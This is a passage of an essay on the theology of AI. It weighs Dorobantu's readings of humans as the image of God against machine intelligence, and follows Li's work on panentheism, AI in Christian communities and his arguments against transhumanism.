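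On the substantive reading, the image of God is a mental capacity, usually reason. Few theologians still defend this, because biologists since Darwin have found most of the supposedly unique human capacities, at least in part, in other animals. AI adds a second problem, because although humans may be more rational than other animals, they are not the most rational thing possible.

On the functional reading, humans are the image of God because they rule and care for the earth on God's behalf, as a king in the ancient Near East was the image of a god because he ruled for that god. If the image is a role of this kind, a machine that performed it better could take it over. Dorobantu admits that humans, who have built factory farms and warmed the atmosphere, have not set a high standard. He replies that the role is partly priestly. Following the Romanian Orthodox theologian Dumitru Stăniloae,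 he holds that humans are to raise the world towards God, in free cooperation with God. A machine that managed the world's fisheries perfectly would not be doing that. Nor would one that filled the cosmos with intelligence, as the futurist Ray Kurzweil hopes machines will, because information is not spirit and the task belongs to a relationship of love.

This reply protects the functional reading by redefining the job as one where nobody can measure how well anyone does it. It also makes the job depend on a relationship, so it relies mostly on the relational reading, which holds that humans image God in their relationships with God and one another.

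Dorobantu concedes that nobody can prove a machine lacks a self, since nobody can explain how humans come to have one. But he expects machines of human-level ability to be very unlike humans, with different senses, memories and needs. People form relationships because they are incomplete and can be hurt. A machine with backup copies on several computers is close to immortal, and one that calculates the best outcome of every decision would never fall in love, because doing so is unreasonable. In Christian belief, God became vulnerable in Christ and died on a cross. Dorobantu concludes that people resemble God more in their vulnerability and love than in their intelligence.

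The idea is appealing, but its forecast about machines is weak. The journal accepted the article on 30 November 2022, the day OpenAI released ChatGPT. Programs that learn from vast amounts of human writing have turned out much less like cold calculators than Dorobantu expected, and people do mistake them for human beings. This does not show that the programs have selves, but it does make "machines will be too rational for love" a poor way to distinguish them from humans.

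Designers also choose whether to make a machine invulnerable, since they could build one without backups. Klara, in *Klara and the Sun*, has only one body. She gives up some of the fluid inside it to try to save Josie, and ends up in a scrapyard. *Artificial Intelligence and the Imago Dei in Contemporary Speculative Fiction* (Dear, 2022), a Glasgow master's thesis, uses the novel to examine the doctrine that humans are made in the image of God. If that image is vulnerable love, Klara has a better claim to it than most of the humans in the book. But building such a machine would mean making it able to suffer, which is one of Li's reasons for not building AGI.

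Li uses the doctrine of *imago Dei* (the image of God), though apparently not in the main articles on AI. In the 2020 article, Li found God's creativity reflected in the world as well as in the human mind, which extends the image well beyond human beings. The abstracts of the two 2023 articles on AGI do not mention *imago Dei*, but the title of Li's 2024 parish lecture does.

Dorobantu wants to know what will still be distinctive about humans once machines catch up. The answer matters less to someone who accepts Li's argument about panentheism. Like Li, Dorobantu wants human dignity to rest on people's relationships with God and one another rather than on their intellect. For a panentheist, everything already has a relationship with God. The remaining dispute is whether the human relationship is different in kind, so that God asks something of people that God does not ask of other creatures.

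### Remaining human

Li wrote about churches in 2025, in "Reflektioner om AI i kristna religiösa samfund" ("Reflections on AI in Christian religious communities"). The Swedish title could refer to what these communities think about AI or to how they use it. The doctrine has practical consequences for them. On Dorobantu's account, a chatbot might draft a good sermon but could not be the congregation's priest, because it would not have the relationship with God that the role requires.

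In 2026 Li turned to transhumanism, the view that humans should use technology to overcome their biological limits. Uppsala University lists two works from that year, "Remaining human – rejecting transhumanism" and the Swedish "Att förbli mänskligt: Ett argument mot transhumanism" ("Remaining human: An argument against transhumanism"). The titles show that Li rejects transhumanism, but not why.

In the encyclopedia article *Transhumanism*, Farman (2022) identifies the movement's core claim as the idea that the mind is reducible to information. If that were true, a person might be moved into a computer much as a file is. Li's earlier work contains a reason to doubt it. If a mind needs a body and surroundings, a copied pattern leaves out much of the person. This objection does not apply to the many people who want a longer life or a better memory but do not want to become software.

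It is unclear how Li's defence of remaining human fits with the earlier criticism of putting humans at the centre. Farman describes transhumanism as a movement that questions the figure of the human at the centre of humanism. Li questioned something similar in 2023, so Li and the transhumanists seem to oppose the same view.

There is no contradiction, because who matters and what we should become are different questions. A person can believe that cats matter without wanting to become a cat. Transhumanists may even be more anthropocentric than someone who is content to age and die like other animals. Many of them want far more intelligence, the ability humans are proudest of, and treat the rest of the body as badly designed. Li would contradict the earlier view only if he argued that people should remain human because humans are the best thing there is.

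Virtue ethics offers a way to avoid this. People can only show courage when there is danger and patience when they have to wait, and they learn compassion partly by being ill and by nursing others. This could be a reason to keep some human limits without ranking humans above anything else. But as it stands, the argument would also count against inventions that almost nobody regrets. Spectacles and hip replacements overcome biological limits, and the smallpox vaccine took away many opportunities for compassion. Li would need some way to distinguish the limits that help people grow from those that only make them miserable.

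Li's process philosophy makes it harder to object to changing human nature. If even God changes, and creativity exists at every level of reality, it would be odd to insist that human nature alone should stay the same. Li can still argue that a particular change would be for the worse, but he has to make that case separately for each technology, and he may reach very different conclusions about a memory implant and a new hip.
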